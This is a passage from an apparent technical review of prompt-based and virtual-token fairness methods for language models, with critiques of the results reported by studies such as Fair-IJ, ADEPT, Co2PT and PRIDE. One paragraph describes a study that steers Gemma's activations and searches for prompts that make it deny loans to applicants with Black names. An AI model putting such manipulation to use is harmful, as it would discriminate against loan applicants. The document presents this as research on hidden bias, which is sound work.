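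The triggers trained with λ = 0 had no fairness term in their loss, yet they halved the parity gap and cut the equalised odds gap by a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.040. Inserting unfamiliar tokens may itself disturb the classifier in a way that narrows these gaps. The researchers also kept the version of each trigger with the smallest gap on validation data, which favours versions whose gap was small by chance. The adversary therefore accounts only for the further drop in the equalised odds gap, from 0.040 to 0.011.

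Some of the published standard deviations cannot be right, so it is hard to tell how much chance affected the results. For adversarial fine-tuning at λ = 1, the parity gap averages 0.000 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.033, which is impossible because the gap is never negative.

Five-word triggers were enough to reduce the gaps between groups. Even a single word helped, and longer triggers gave similar gaps, but accuracy fell as the trigger grew. With hard triggers trained for demographic parity, accuracy fell from 91.3% with one word to 89.0% with twenty, close to that of a constant predictor.

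The method also worked with little tuning data. With 1% of the tuning set, or about 450 comments, the soft trigger left an equalised odds gap of 0.033, while adversarial fine-tuning on the same data left a gap of 0.060, slightly worse than no treatment. The trigger kept about half of the improvement it achieved with the full set. However, the researchers describe shrinking only the tuning set. They chose among versions of the trigger using a validation set of 45,180 comments, which someone with only 450 group-labelled comments couldn't do.

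Zhang and colleagues then applied triggers to a BERT classifier trained with a different seed and found a similar balance of fairness and accuracy. A user could therefore train a trigger on a copy of a model and use it on the original without access to the original's weights. This is a fairly easy case of transfer, because the two classifiers shared an architecture, pretraining and data.

Similar triggers work on other kinds of input. When a model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, a learned border around the image reduced the equalised odds gap between genders from 0.231 to 0.167, while accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. When Zhang and colleagues treated the image model as a black box, they had to estimate gradients from 30 queries. They could still narrow the gap, but accuracy fell by a large amount.

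### Evidence that the trigger masks religion

Hard triggers can help check the theory because people can read them. One trigger trained on comments about religion was "paul long course parish body". Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise which religion a comment mentions, which it did almost perfectly on held-out comments. Given only the trigger, this classifier returned scores of 0.98 for Christian, 0.04 for Muslim and 0.03 for other religions. Attaching the trigger to the harmless comment "muslims need to take a look in the mirror" lowered the toxicity classifier's score from 0.149 to 0.073.

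Two other triggers lowered the score to 0.069 and 0.054. One contained "diocesan", and the religion classifier also classified it as Christian. The other contained "hebrew" and "armenian", and the classifier assigned it mainly to other religions.

This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The comment's score was already well below a threshold of 0.5, so none of the triggers changed a decision. The religion classifier was run on the trigger alone, without the word "muslims", so its scores don't show that the trigger hides a religion the comment names. A simpler explanation may be that words such as "parish" make any text look less toxic, including abuse.

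A better test follows from the theorem. In the simplified model, a trigger that strongly indicates Muslims should equalise error rates just as well as one that indicates Christians, because either makes every comment appear to belong to the same group. If only the Christian trigger narrowed the gap, masking could not fully explain the effect. Nobody appears to have run this comparison, and all three published triggers point away from Islam. The accuracy term may favour such triggers, since most comments are harmless and the classifier may associate Christian words with harmless text.

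### Are equal outcomes from false information fair?

If the masking account is right, a comment about Muslims avoids being wrongly flagged because the classifier has received false evidence that the comment is about Christians.

The best defence is that using the trigger resembles removing names from job applications, because it stops the group from affecting a decision it should not affect. The system doesn't need to know anyone's group or apply a different threshold to each. The false information doesn't deceive any person. Someone who posts a harmless remark about a mosque cares whether it stays online, and a correct decision is still correct however the classifier reached it.

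The best objection is that the trigger gives the classifier wrong information about the group, whereas removing names only withholds information. The trigger also makes the classifier's treatment of one group the standard for all. This is harmful when the group is relevant. "They should go back where they came from" may be abuse in a comment about Muslim immigrants and harmless in one about pilgrims returning from Rome. A classifier that takes every comment to be about Christians could miss the abuse, which would harm the people the trigger was supposed to protect.

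The bias also remains in the frozen weights. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined this problem in mortgage decisions, without triggers. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The model approved about 27% of each group. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two sets of names. When they multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to a middle layer, nearly all of the 32 approved applications with White names in their test became denials. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect.

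An addition that large is far outside normal operation, so on its own it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The prompt attack is more worrying. Another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most damaging instruction was to consider the applicant's name and region, which left approval rates at 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. Two instructions that didn't mention names had weaker effects, with rates of 15.6% against 7.8% and 19.6% against 17.8%. Equal decisions under one prompt are therefore poor evidence that decisions will stay equal when the prompt changes.

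The defence is strong where group membership is irrelevant to the right answer, as it should be in lending. It is weaker for toxicity, because whether a remark is abusive often depends on whom it is about. A moderator could reasonably use a trigger as a patch after checking how much harmless text the classifier flags and how much abuse it misses for each group. The published results, like those for Fair-IJ, combine these rates into one gap.

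### Soft prompts and their competitors on tabular data

The input for a decision about a person is often a row in a table. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues turned such rows into text and asked language models for yes-or-no predictions. Two of the datasets, Adult (from the 1994 US census) and ACS Income (from 2018), concern whether a person earns more than $50,000. The others concern credit risk in Germany and public health insurance (ACS Coverage). The researchers aimed for demographic parity between men and women.

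They trained 50 virtual tokens, starting from the embeddings of a written task description. The loss included a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average probability of a positive answer. The 1,000 training examples had no true labels, so the researchers used the model's own earlier predictions instead. They compared this with three methods that use ordinary text:

- **Prompt search:** a language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees the resulting selection rates and tries again, for 100 rounds.
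- **Example selection:** the prompt includes similar people of the same sex, and the researchers vary how many of the women and men shown have a positive label.
- **Self-revision:** a large model makes predictions for 40 people at once, compares the rates for men and women, and changes some answers if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the demographic parity ratio, for which 1 means equality.

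| Model and method | Adult | German Credit | ACS Coverage | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 77 / 0.78 | 56 / 0.80 | 62 / 0.73 | 71 / 0.88 |
| Prompt search | 77 / 0.94 | 57 / 0.95 | 67 / 0.96 | 74 / 0.92 |
| Example selection | 76 / 0.94 | 63 / 0.91 | 61 / 0.96 | 73 / 0.90 |
| Soft prompt | 73 / 0.94 | 66 / 0.97 | 59 / 0.97 | 69 / 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 83 / 0.36 | 62 / 0.82 | 67 / 0.49 | 76 / 0.86 |
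| Prompt search | 81 / 0.55 | 70 / 0.90 | 66 / 0.94 | 71 / 0.92 |
| Example selection | 80 / 0.93 | 57 / 0.95 | 66 / 0.93 | 76 / 0.99 |
| Soft prompt | 75 / 0.90 | 65 / 0.97 | 56 / 0.92 | 75 / 0.85 |

Soft prompts usually equalised selection rates, but they had the lowest accuracy of the three methods in five of the eight comparisons. On ACS Income they didn't improve Mistral's ratio, although Cherepanova and colleagues state that soft prompts improved parity on every dataset. Soft prompts also took the most computation, at about 120 GPU-hours per model and dataset, compared with 35 for prompt search and 60 for one run of example selection. The researchers recommend prompt search and example selection for general use and suggest that soft prompts may suit smaller models. They think the model-generated labels or sensitivity to training settings may explain the poor accuracy, so soft prompts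 might do better with real labels.

None of these numbers is very reliable. The researchers chose among candidate prompts partly by their parity on the test set, which makes the reported ratios too favourable. They estimated accuracy for that choice from only 50 labelled people, so chance alone can easily shift the estimate by six points. A higher parity ratio also doesn't mean that errors are more equal between groups. With Llama on Adult, the soft prompt raised the parity ratio from 0.78 to 0.94 but lowered the equalised odds ratio from 0.90 to 0.84.

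Self-revision had stronger effects on larger models. On Adult, it raised the parity ratio of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 0.50 to 0.98 and lowered its accuracy from 79% to 73%. On ACS Coverage, parity got worse for both models tested. Self-revision changes the model's answers about some people because of their sex, and example selection shows the model different evidence for women and men. A soft prompt or a written instruction is the same for everyone, which may matter to anyone who objects to unequal treatment as well as unequal results.

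### Tokens that choose the examples

Virtual tokens can also help to pick examples for another model. In *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024) trained ten tokens on LLaMA-2-7B to predict income from the Adult data. The researchers added 30,000 artificial people to the 30,000 real ones to keep the tokens from learning the link between sex and income. For each artificial person, the software picks an income label at random, then draws attributes such as education and occupation from real people who match the choices so far. It picks the person's sex at random, independently of the income label and these attributes. It then chooses marital status and family relationship, which can reveal sex through words like "husband", based on that sex.

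After training, the researchers gave the model each real person's data with the correct answer and measured the probability it then assigned to the ten tokens. They kept the 100 people with the highest probabilities as a pool of examples and added four of them to each new question. Because the examples are ordinary text, they also work with models that don't accept virtual tokens.

The test set contained equal numbers of men and women with high and low incomes. Accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, and a perfect classifier has no parity gap.

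| Prompt | Model that answers | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 69.9 | 0.08 |
| Examples chosen by tokens trained on real data only | LLaMA-2-7B | 70.0 | 0.17 |
| Examples chosen by fair tokens | LLaMA-2-7B | 68.5 | 0.02 |
| Fair tokens themselves, with random examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 76.0 | 0.06 |
| Random examples | LLaMA-2-13B | 76.0 | 0.14 |
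| Examples chosen by tokens trained on real data only | LLaMA-2-13B | 77.5 | 0.16 |
| Examples chosen by fair tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | 75.7 | 0.08 |

Examples chosen using tokens trained only on real data more than doubled the smaller model's gap. The artificial data reversed this effect, and the benefit carried over to the larger model. Its gap in true positive rates also fell, from 0.11 with random examples to 0.03. Simply telling the larger model to be fair and giving it a balanced set of examples left a parity gap of 0.20.

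When Bhaila and colleagues put the fair tokens directly into the prompt, the 7-billion-weight model matched the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight model with random examples and had less than half its gap between groups. For someone who can insert virtual tokens, using them only to choose examples lowers accuracy by 7.5 points but also narrows the gap.

The smallest gaps are probably larger than they look. On the smaller model, the difference in true positive rates averaged 0.01 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Five non-negative numbers can't have that average and spread, so the researchers must have averaged signed differences. Some runs favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences partly cancelled out.

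A later paper, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), compared choosing examples with fine-tuning on the full training data across six tabular tasks, and found fine-tuning significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Other researchers correct the decisions of models whose weights they cannot access. The method in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) prompts a closed model to predict both the label and the group, then uses those predictions to adjust the final decisions. The method in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) changes the sensitive attribute in a text, compares the model's answers to each version and corrects those that look unfair. When Llama 3 predicted criminal reoffending, this method improved fairness between racial groups by up to 27 percentage points. It targets the same dependence on group information as a fairness trigger, but checks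 each input separately and needs no training.

### Gaps left by tokens trained for accuracy alone

Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, trained eight virtual tokens to classify text as positive, neutral or negative, aiming only for accuracy and adding no fairness term. They used six OPT models from Meta, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and two LLaMA models. For each model, they trained tokens separately on tweets and on film reviews, using 15 seeds each time and keeping the five most accurate results.

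They then tested the classifiers on template sentences that differ only in the identity they mention, such as "I identify as [sexual orientation]". Each template has the same sentiment for every group, so differences in error rates come from the identity words. With tokens trained on tweets, seven of the eight models wrongly called sentences about homosexual people negative significantly more often than average. With tokens trained on film reviews, at least five did. With either set of tokens, at least five models made fewer such errors than average on sentences about bisexual people.

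Tian and colleagues propose using soft prompts to measure bias. They argue that training only a few numbers leaves less room for bias from the training task, and that learned tokens avoid the bias a person might introduce when writing a prompt. The first argument is plausible but untested, since they didn't compare the results with full fine-tuning. The age results also call for caution, because they show that the tokens measure the tuning data as well as the model. Sentences about old people had an excess of wrongly negative labels with tokens trained on tweets, but not with tokens trained on film reviews.

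*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests that virtual tokens can even make models less fair. The researchers adapted four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights to ordinary conversation data and analysed 235 of the resulting versions. They tested fairness with questions such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths. Often the text doesn't say, and the right answer is "unknown". Prompt tuning and P-tuning, a related method, reduced accuracy on these questions more often than LoRA and IA³, which rescales parts of the model's internal computations. The effect depended heavily on the model. Before tuning, Qwen was right on 95% of the questions without enough information, and Gemma on 28%. The researchers advise starting from a well-aligned model, preferring methods such as LoRA, and checking each group separately after tuning, even when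 the training data look harmless.

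## Experiments that train tokens to reduce stereotypes

FairReprogram and Fair-IJ start from a particular decision, such as whether to flag a comment. Other researchers use learned vectors to weaken the stereotypes a model picked up in pretraining, often before anyone has chosen a task for it. Their methods start from lists of paired words, such as "he" and "she", and need no group labels. Most of the tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences or words.

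### ADEPT: matching distances to neutral words

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ADEPT*, worked with a frozen BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 335 million weights. They collected news sentences containing male words such as "uncle", female counterparts such as "aunt", or words that should favour neither, such as "science". They then average the model's internal vectors for all the male words into one vector and do the same for the female words. For each group's average *e<sup>a</sup>*, the closeness of neutral word *j*, with vector *e<sub>j</sub>*, is

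$$p_j^{a} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|e^{a}-e_j\|^2/2\rho^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\|e^{a}-e_k\|^2/2\rho^2\right)}.$$

A nearby word gets a large share and a distant one a small share, and the shares add up to 1. The constant ρ controls how quickly a share falls with distance. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{JS}\left(P^{\text{male}} \,\|\, P^{\text{female}}\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(M \,\|\, M'\right).$$

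The first term measures how much the two groups' average shares differ. Suppose "science" and "art" are the only neutral words. If their shares are 0.75 and 0.25 for the male average and the reverse for the female average, the term is about 0.19. It falls to zero when both averages have the same shares. Because the term compares averages, it can be zero even if "uncle" and "aunt" differ, as long as such differences cancel out over the whole list.

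The second term penalises differences between the model's internal vectors with the prompt (*M*′) and without it (*M*). Training on the first term alone could succeed by making all words look alike, which would ruin the model.

ADEPT is prefix tuning in the sense used here, although Yang and colleagues call it prompt tuning. Its 40 prompt positions have 1.97 million trainable numbers, which matches separate key and value vectors of 1,024 numbers each in all 24 layers (40 × 24 × 2 × 1,024). Forty such vectors at the input would have only 40,960. ADEPT's results are therefore weak evidence about tokens that enter only at the input.

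The experiments tested the model on three benchmarks. SEAT places words in simple template sentences and checks whether, for example, male terms lie closer to maths and female terms closer to the arts. Its effect size is the difference in average association divided by the standard deviation. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means an association opposite to the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet give the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped version as more likely. StereoSet also has a language score, which measures how often the model rates a meaningful completion as more likely than an unrelated one.

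| Test (ideal score) | Original BERT-large | ADEPT | Same loss, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, career and family (0) | 0.369 | 0.120 | 0.328 |
| SEAT, maths and arts (0) | 0.418 | −0.571 | −0.270 |
| SEAT, science and arts (0) | −0.259 | 0.132 | −0.140 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50) | 55.73 | 48.85 | 52.29 |
| StereoSet, gender (50) | 59.66 | 56.02 | 57.11 |
| StereoSet language score, gender (100) | 86.34 | 84.65 | 86.01 |

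ADEPT removed most of the career association, but it reversed the maths association and made it larger. The average absolute SEAT effect fell from 0.35 to 0.27, compared with 0.25 when all the weights were trained with the same loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning did not beat the prompt. This is true on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but full fine-tuning had the lower average on SEAT.

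The improvement on CrowS-Pairs is weak evidence because the test is small. The gender part has 262 pairs, and the score fell because the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 128 pairs instead of 146. A model that chose at random would have a standard error of about three points, so even the original score of 55.73 is less than two standard errors from the ideal of 50. The StereoSet gender test is even smaller, with 149 examples built around six words such as "bride" and "stepfather", so a change of 3.6 points corresponds to about five examples.

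Yang and colleagues tested ADEPT on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet after 500 training steps but on SEAT after ten passes over the data, so no single trained prompt produced all of its scores. They also don't report how much the scores vary across random seeds.

A rival method in the same experiment shows why the language score matters. It fine-tunes BERT to remove gender information from neutral words. Over all the StereoSet categories, it had the best stereotype score of the four models, 51.5, but its language score fell from 84 to 58, not far from the 50 that random choices would give. A model that can no longer process language well enough to favor one sentence over another will show no preference for stereotypes, just as a model that makes the same prediction for everyone will show no gap between groups.

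### Co2PT: training on swapped sentences

ADEPT debiases a model before it learns a task. *Co2PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) debiases the model while it learns the task, because debiased models can pick up bias again during later training. It freezes BERT-base, adds 20 learned vectors to every layer, and trains these with a classification or scoring head. For each training sentence with a gendered word, it creates a counterfactual by swapping that word, so "The man is playing the piano" becomes "The woman is playing the piano".

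The loss adds a contrastive term to the ordinary task loss. If *h<sub>i</sub>* represents sentence *i* together with the prompt, and *h*′<sub>i</sub> represents its swapped version, the contrastive term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_j)/\tau}}.$$

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the swapped sentences in the same training batch, and τ is 0.05. Suppose a batch has two sentences, and the first has a similarity of 0.9 to its counterpart and 0.8 to the other sentence's counterpart. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.8, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pulls each pair together while keeping different sentences apart, which stops the model from giving every sentence the same representation.

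Dong and colleagues tested the result on three tasks rather than on stereotype preferences. In Bias-STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are. It should rate "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" as equally similar to "A nurse is walking", and the score is the average difference between the two ratings. In Bias-NLI, the model decides whether a sentence such as "The nurse ate a bagel" follows from "The woman ate a bagel". The second sentence neither implies nor contradicts the first, so the right label is always "neutral". In Bias-in-Bios, the model identifies a person's occupation from a biography, with 28 options. The last two columns of the table use the frozen model.

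| Test (ideal score) | All weights trained | Learned vectors, ordinary loss | Learned vectors, Co2PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-STS-B, average difference (0) | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.058 |
| Bias-NLI, share labelled neutral (1) | 0.868 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| Bias-in-Bios, true positive rate gap in points (0) | 2.82 | 3.17 | 2.54 |
| Bias-in-Bios, typical gap per occupation (0) | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.123 |

Learned vectors trained for accuracy alone were more biased than full fine-tuning in every row of the table, so freezing the model did not prevent bias. Co2PT reduced bias below the level of full fine-tuning on the two template tests. It had a much smaller effect on real biographies, where the typical gap per occupation remained slightly worse than with full fine-tuning. The template tests also closely resemble Co2PT's training, since both swap a gendered word in an otherwise identical sentence.

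A model that labelled everything neutral would get a perfect score on Bias-NLI. Co2PT did not do this, but it was less accurate on the underlying task than full fine-tuning (88.6% versus 90.9%).

Most of the gain came from the contrastive term. Adding the swapped sentences as ordinary training examples lowered the Bias-STS-B difference only from 0.321 to 0.291. A contrastive loss that paired each sentence with a second encoding of itself, instead of its swapped version, lowered it to 0.161. Some of Co2PT's effect may therefore come from more stable sentence representations rather than from anything specific to gender.

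### The two-stage method: first widen, then close

In *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) instead train virtual tokens to make BERT's representations of a sentence and its gender-swapped version less alike. This first stage of their method, CCPA, adjusts three to nine tokens while BERT stays frozen, and a penalty keeps the representations within the range of ordinary text. The second stage fixes the tokens and trains BERT's weights to bring the two versions back together, while continuing to train it to predict hidden words. The idea is that a model learns more from closing a large difference than from closing a small one.

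CCPA uses its tokens to make the training examples harder, and it changes BERT's own weights. Deleting the learned vectors undoes ADEPT and Co2PT, but undoing CCPA requires a copy of the weights from before training.

With three tokens, the average size of the SEAT effects fell from 0.621 to 0.249, the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.9 to 51.6 and the StereoSet score from 60.3 to 56.6. To check whether the tokens contributed, Li and colleagues also ran the second stage without them. The SEAT and CrowS-Pairs results were clearly worse, at 0.347 and 60.4, but StereoSet was better, at 54.8. The language score was also three points lower, so a weaker model may explain part of the better StereoSet result.

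### Prefixes, input tokens and adapters compared

These studies use different losses, data and numbers of parameters, so they can't show which kind of learned component works best. Xie and Lukasiewicz used the same data and loss for each kind. They swapped words for gender, race or religion in English Wikipedia text and trained BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to predict the balanced text. The loss has no fairness term, so any reduction in stereotypes comes from the balanced data.

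They compared prefix tuning, prompt tuning at the input, and adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted into each layer. All three methods leave the original weights frozen. Each cell gives the CrowS-Pairs score followed by the StereoSet score, averaged over five seeds.

| Model and bias | Unchanged | All weights trained | Prefix tuning | Input tokens | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
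| BERT, gender | 57.3 / 60.3 | 56.1 / 56.4 | 53.6 / 57.8 | 57.6 / 58.1 | 51.7 / 56.0 |
| GPT-2, gender | 56.9 / 62.7 | 55.9 / 61.9 | 54.7 / 61.4 | 54.1 / 61.3 | 52.3 / 60.3 |
| BERT, race | 62.3 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 57.7 | 57.4 / 57.0 | 58.3 / 58.2 | 57.2 / 59.1 |
| GPT-2, race | 59.7 / 58.9 | 60.0 / 56.7 | 59.6 / 57.5 | 58.8 / 57.7 | 61.3 / 57.8 |
| BERT, religion | 62.9 / 59.7 | 65.3 / 60.8 | 72.8 / 60.6 | 83.1 / 60.1 | 68.0 / 58.9 |
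| GPT-2, religion | 62.9 / 63.3 | 54.9 / 64.4 | 61.0 / 65.2 | 58.3 / 64.9 | 62.1 / 62.1 |

For gender, adapters scored best among these methods on both tests with both models. On GPT-2, input tokens did slightly better than prefix tuning with a twenty-fourth of the parameters, but they did not improve BERT's CrowS-Pairs score.

For race, no method was clearly best. On BERT, every method lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by four to five points, but none significantly improved the StereoSet score. On GPT-2, only input tokens significantly improved both scores, though full fine-tuning did better on StereoSet. These experiments needed 192 or 384 learned positions instead of 16, which takes up a good part of the 512 positions that BERT can read.

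The worst failure was on religion, where input tokens raised BERT's preference for the stereotyped sentence from 63% to 83%, or about 21 more of the 105 pairs. The same method lowered GPT-2's preference to 58%. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the cause is the word lists, which are shorter and contain more ambiguous words for race and religion. A debiasing method based on written descriptions of the bias did better overall on these two categories.

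Adapters reduced gender stereotypes most but harmed GPT-2's language ability more than the other two small methods did. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 29.7 to 35.3 with adapters, 31.4 with prefix tuning and 30.6 with input tokens. Full fine-tuning raised it to 81.8. BERT's equivalent measure improved with all three small methods, probably because the test text also comes from Wikipedia. When input tokens were trained to reduce religious stereotypes in GPT-2, perplexity averaged 43.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8, so at least one training run must have damaged the model badly.

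Gender debiasing with the three small methods also made BERT less accurate on one set of factual questions. The correct answer was among its top ten predictions 28.7% of the time before debiasing and 22.0% to 23.2% afterwards. These methods needed four to five hours of training on BERT instead of six, and 12 to 17 gigabytes of memory instead of 19. The savings are modest because the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen layers.

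### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

BERT and GPT-2 are very different from the models people use now. Only three experiments from 2025, and none from 2026, appear to have trained virtual tokens on newer generative models to study or reduce stereotypes. All three used open models much less capable than the leading ones, and only two trained the tokens to make a model less biased.

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, put ten virtual tokens in front of the input of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and trained them on 3.1 million sentences from news articles about LGBTQIA+ people. They compared the tokens with LoRA. Their test, an extended version of WinoQueer, pairs negative or stereotyped sentences that differ only in the identity they mention, such as "gay" and "straight". A score of 50 is neutral, and a higher score indicates bias against queer people. For gender identity, the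 averages were:

| Model | Unchanged | Ten virtual tokens | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 82.0 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 75.9 | 21.1 |

The tokens made no significant difference overall (*p* = 0.7). LoRA was a substantial improvement for Llama and Mistral, but it moved Gemma from 25 points above neutral to 29 points below, which reversed the bias and made it slightly larger. Menke and Hagendorff describe LoRA as a substantial improvement, but their significance test counts every fall in the score as a reduction in bias, even below the neutral score of 50.

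This was a weak test of what tokens can do. The loss measured only how well the model predicted the news text, LoRA had about 80 times as many trainable parameters, and the researchers did not tune the settings. A better explanation for the result than the one they give is that ten input vectors can't store much information from millions of varied sentences. They say prompt tuning works only above a billion parameters, but all three models are well above that size.

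In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) got much larger effects with 50 input tokens and a more direct training signal. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model to use less gendered language. They then trained the tokens to make the frozen original imitate the copy's replies, and finally to make it prefer those replies to its own more biased ones. For Llama-2-7B, the tokens contain about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameters.

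On prompts about professions, the share of generated sentences with any gendered word fell from 66% to 1%. The model's preference between male and female pronouns, measured from the probabilities it assigns to them, fell only from 0.63 to 0.49. The first result may overstate the reduction in stereotypes, because the measure counts every "he" or "she", including correct ones. A model that always avoids pronouns scores perfectly, even though it may still describe nurses and engineers in stereotyped ways.

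The tokens also affected unrelated text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, they cut the share that got a toxic reply from 100% to zero, but perplexity rose from 10.0 to 13.2 and a measure of repetition rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Arif and colleagues do not count this drop as a reduction in toxicity.

The third experiment uses a token to create a stereotype. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) adds one new word to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vectors, on 500 paragraphs that attribute a trait, such as always being late, to people from an invented country. It then finds the attention heads that contribute most to the stereotyped answer and switches them off. Like CCPA, it first uses learned vectors to strengthen a bias and then changes the model to remove it. The paper reports fewer stereotypes about real countries with little loss of other abilities,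 but this reduction comes from disabling the heads, which changes how the original model runs.

Newer work on swapped sentences trains the model's weights instead of added tokens. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) equalises the rewards for paired prompts during reinforcement learning. Each of its roughly 2,500 pairs is labelled for whether the demographic detail should affect the answer. Co2PT treats every swap as irrelevant to the answer, which would be wrong for a medical question about pregnancy.

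### Whether better stereotype scores mean fairer decisions

Researchers call tests such as SEAT and CrowS-Pairs intrinsic because they examine the model itself, and they call tests of performance on a task extrinsic. The case against relying on intrinsic tests began with WEAT, the word-level predecessor of SEAT. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), the study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others mentioned earlier, compared WEAT scores with gaps in decisions across several tasks and languages. The scores and the gaps rose together only in very restricted settings.

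The two kinds of test may have measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore took the words for the intrinsic test from the task's own dataset, and found that intrinsic scores could be trusted in some settings but not in others. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with gaps on a task explained only 2.5% of their variation when the researchers computed it on a different dataset. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use their own fixed sentences instead of the task's data, so a moderator has less reason to trust their scores as predictors of bias in toxicity decisions.

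The tests also differ from one another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on Bias-in-Bios and found that their results correlated strongly with a variant of WEAT but less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. Five models are too few to rank the tests with confidence. The difference is starker in Xie and Lukasiewicz's results for religion, where the tokens that raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score by 20 points barely changed its StereoSet score.

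Among the methods described here, CCPA provides the best evidence that a model's stereotype scores and its decisions can improve together. Its debiased BERT had better stereotype scores, and after ordinary fine-tuning on Bias-in-Bios it had a gap of 0.54 points between men and women, compared with 1.19 for the original BERT, and slightly higher accuracy. But in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the original BERT had a gap of 2.82 points on the same dataset. The two baselines differ by more than either method's improvement, so small gains on this test are weak evidence.

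In a counterexample from Dong and colleagues, Auto-Debias, an earlier method with a good reputation on SEAT, did worse than ordinary BERT on Bias-STS-B and Bias-NLI. Li and colleagues' results weaken this evidence, because they measured a SEAT effect of 0.671 for Auto-Debias, worse than BERT's 0.621. But Auto-Debias did improve CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores in their tests, and those gains did not carry over to Bias-STS-B and Bias-NLI.

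The review of earlier work in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) may help reconcile some of these findings. It reports that the links were weak for static word vectors and some fine-tuned models, but stronger when researchers adapted models with prompts or used them to generate text. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning can overwrite what an intrinsic test measured, while a frozen model keeps it. The links might therefore also be stronger for virtual tokens, though the review notes that the stronger results mostly concern generated text rather than structured decisions.

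For now, a better stereotype score is a reason to test a model's decisions but cannot replace that test. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) similarly warns that intrinsic scores can miss bias that appears in use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm that lowering ADEPT's bias scores reduces discrimination, since they measured stereotypes but not gaps in decisions. Dong and colleagues did measure bias on tasks, but they give no stereotype scores for their own method. A direct test would train tokens to lower a frozen model's stereotype score, add the same classifier to the model with and without the tokens, and compare error rates for each group over several seeds.

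## Retraining tests of influence estimates

Fair-IJ drops comments because a formula predicts that the classifier would treat groups more alike without them. The direct way to check such a prediction is to remove the comments, retrain the classifier and compare the actual change with the predicted one. The published results for trigger tokens don't include this comparison, so the evidence on how accurate such predictions are comes from other models.

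### What the test compares

Let *T* be the set of removed comments and θ<sub>−T</sub> the parameters after retraining without them. With the missing factor 1/*N* restored, the two quantities to compare are

$$\text{actual: } M(\theta_{-T}) - M(\theta), \qquad \text{predicted: } -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in T} I_n.$$

Researchers repeat this for many sets and usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual effects put the sets in the same order. A high rank correlation would justify Fair-IJ's choice of comments. The edit also requires the predicted steps themselves to be accurate, because it moves the parameters by those steps. Tuning the scale corrects an error that is the same for all comments, but not one that differs between them.

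The size of *T* also matters. Removing one comment from 269,038 changes the model so little that ordinary variation between training runs can hide the effect. Removing hundreds has a measurable effect, but the formula describes tiny changes in weight and becomes less reliable as *T* grows. Fair-IJ removes up to 2,000 comments at once, so the formula needs to be tested on large sets as well as single comments.

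### Single examples in small and deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi removed single images from the training data of image classifiers and continued training from the old parameters. For each test image, they used the 40 training images with the highest influence. The table gives rank correlations for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Weight decay penalises large parameters during training.

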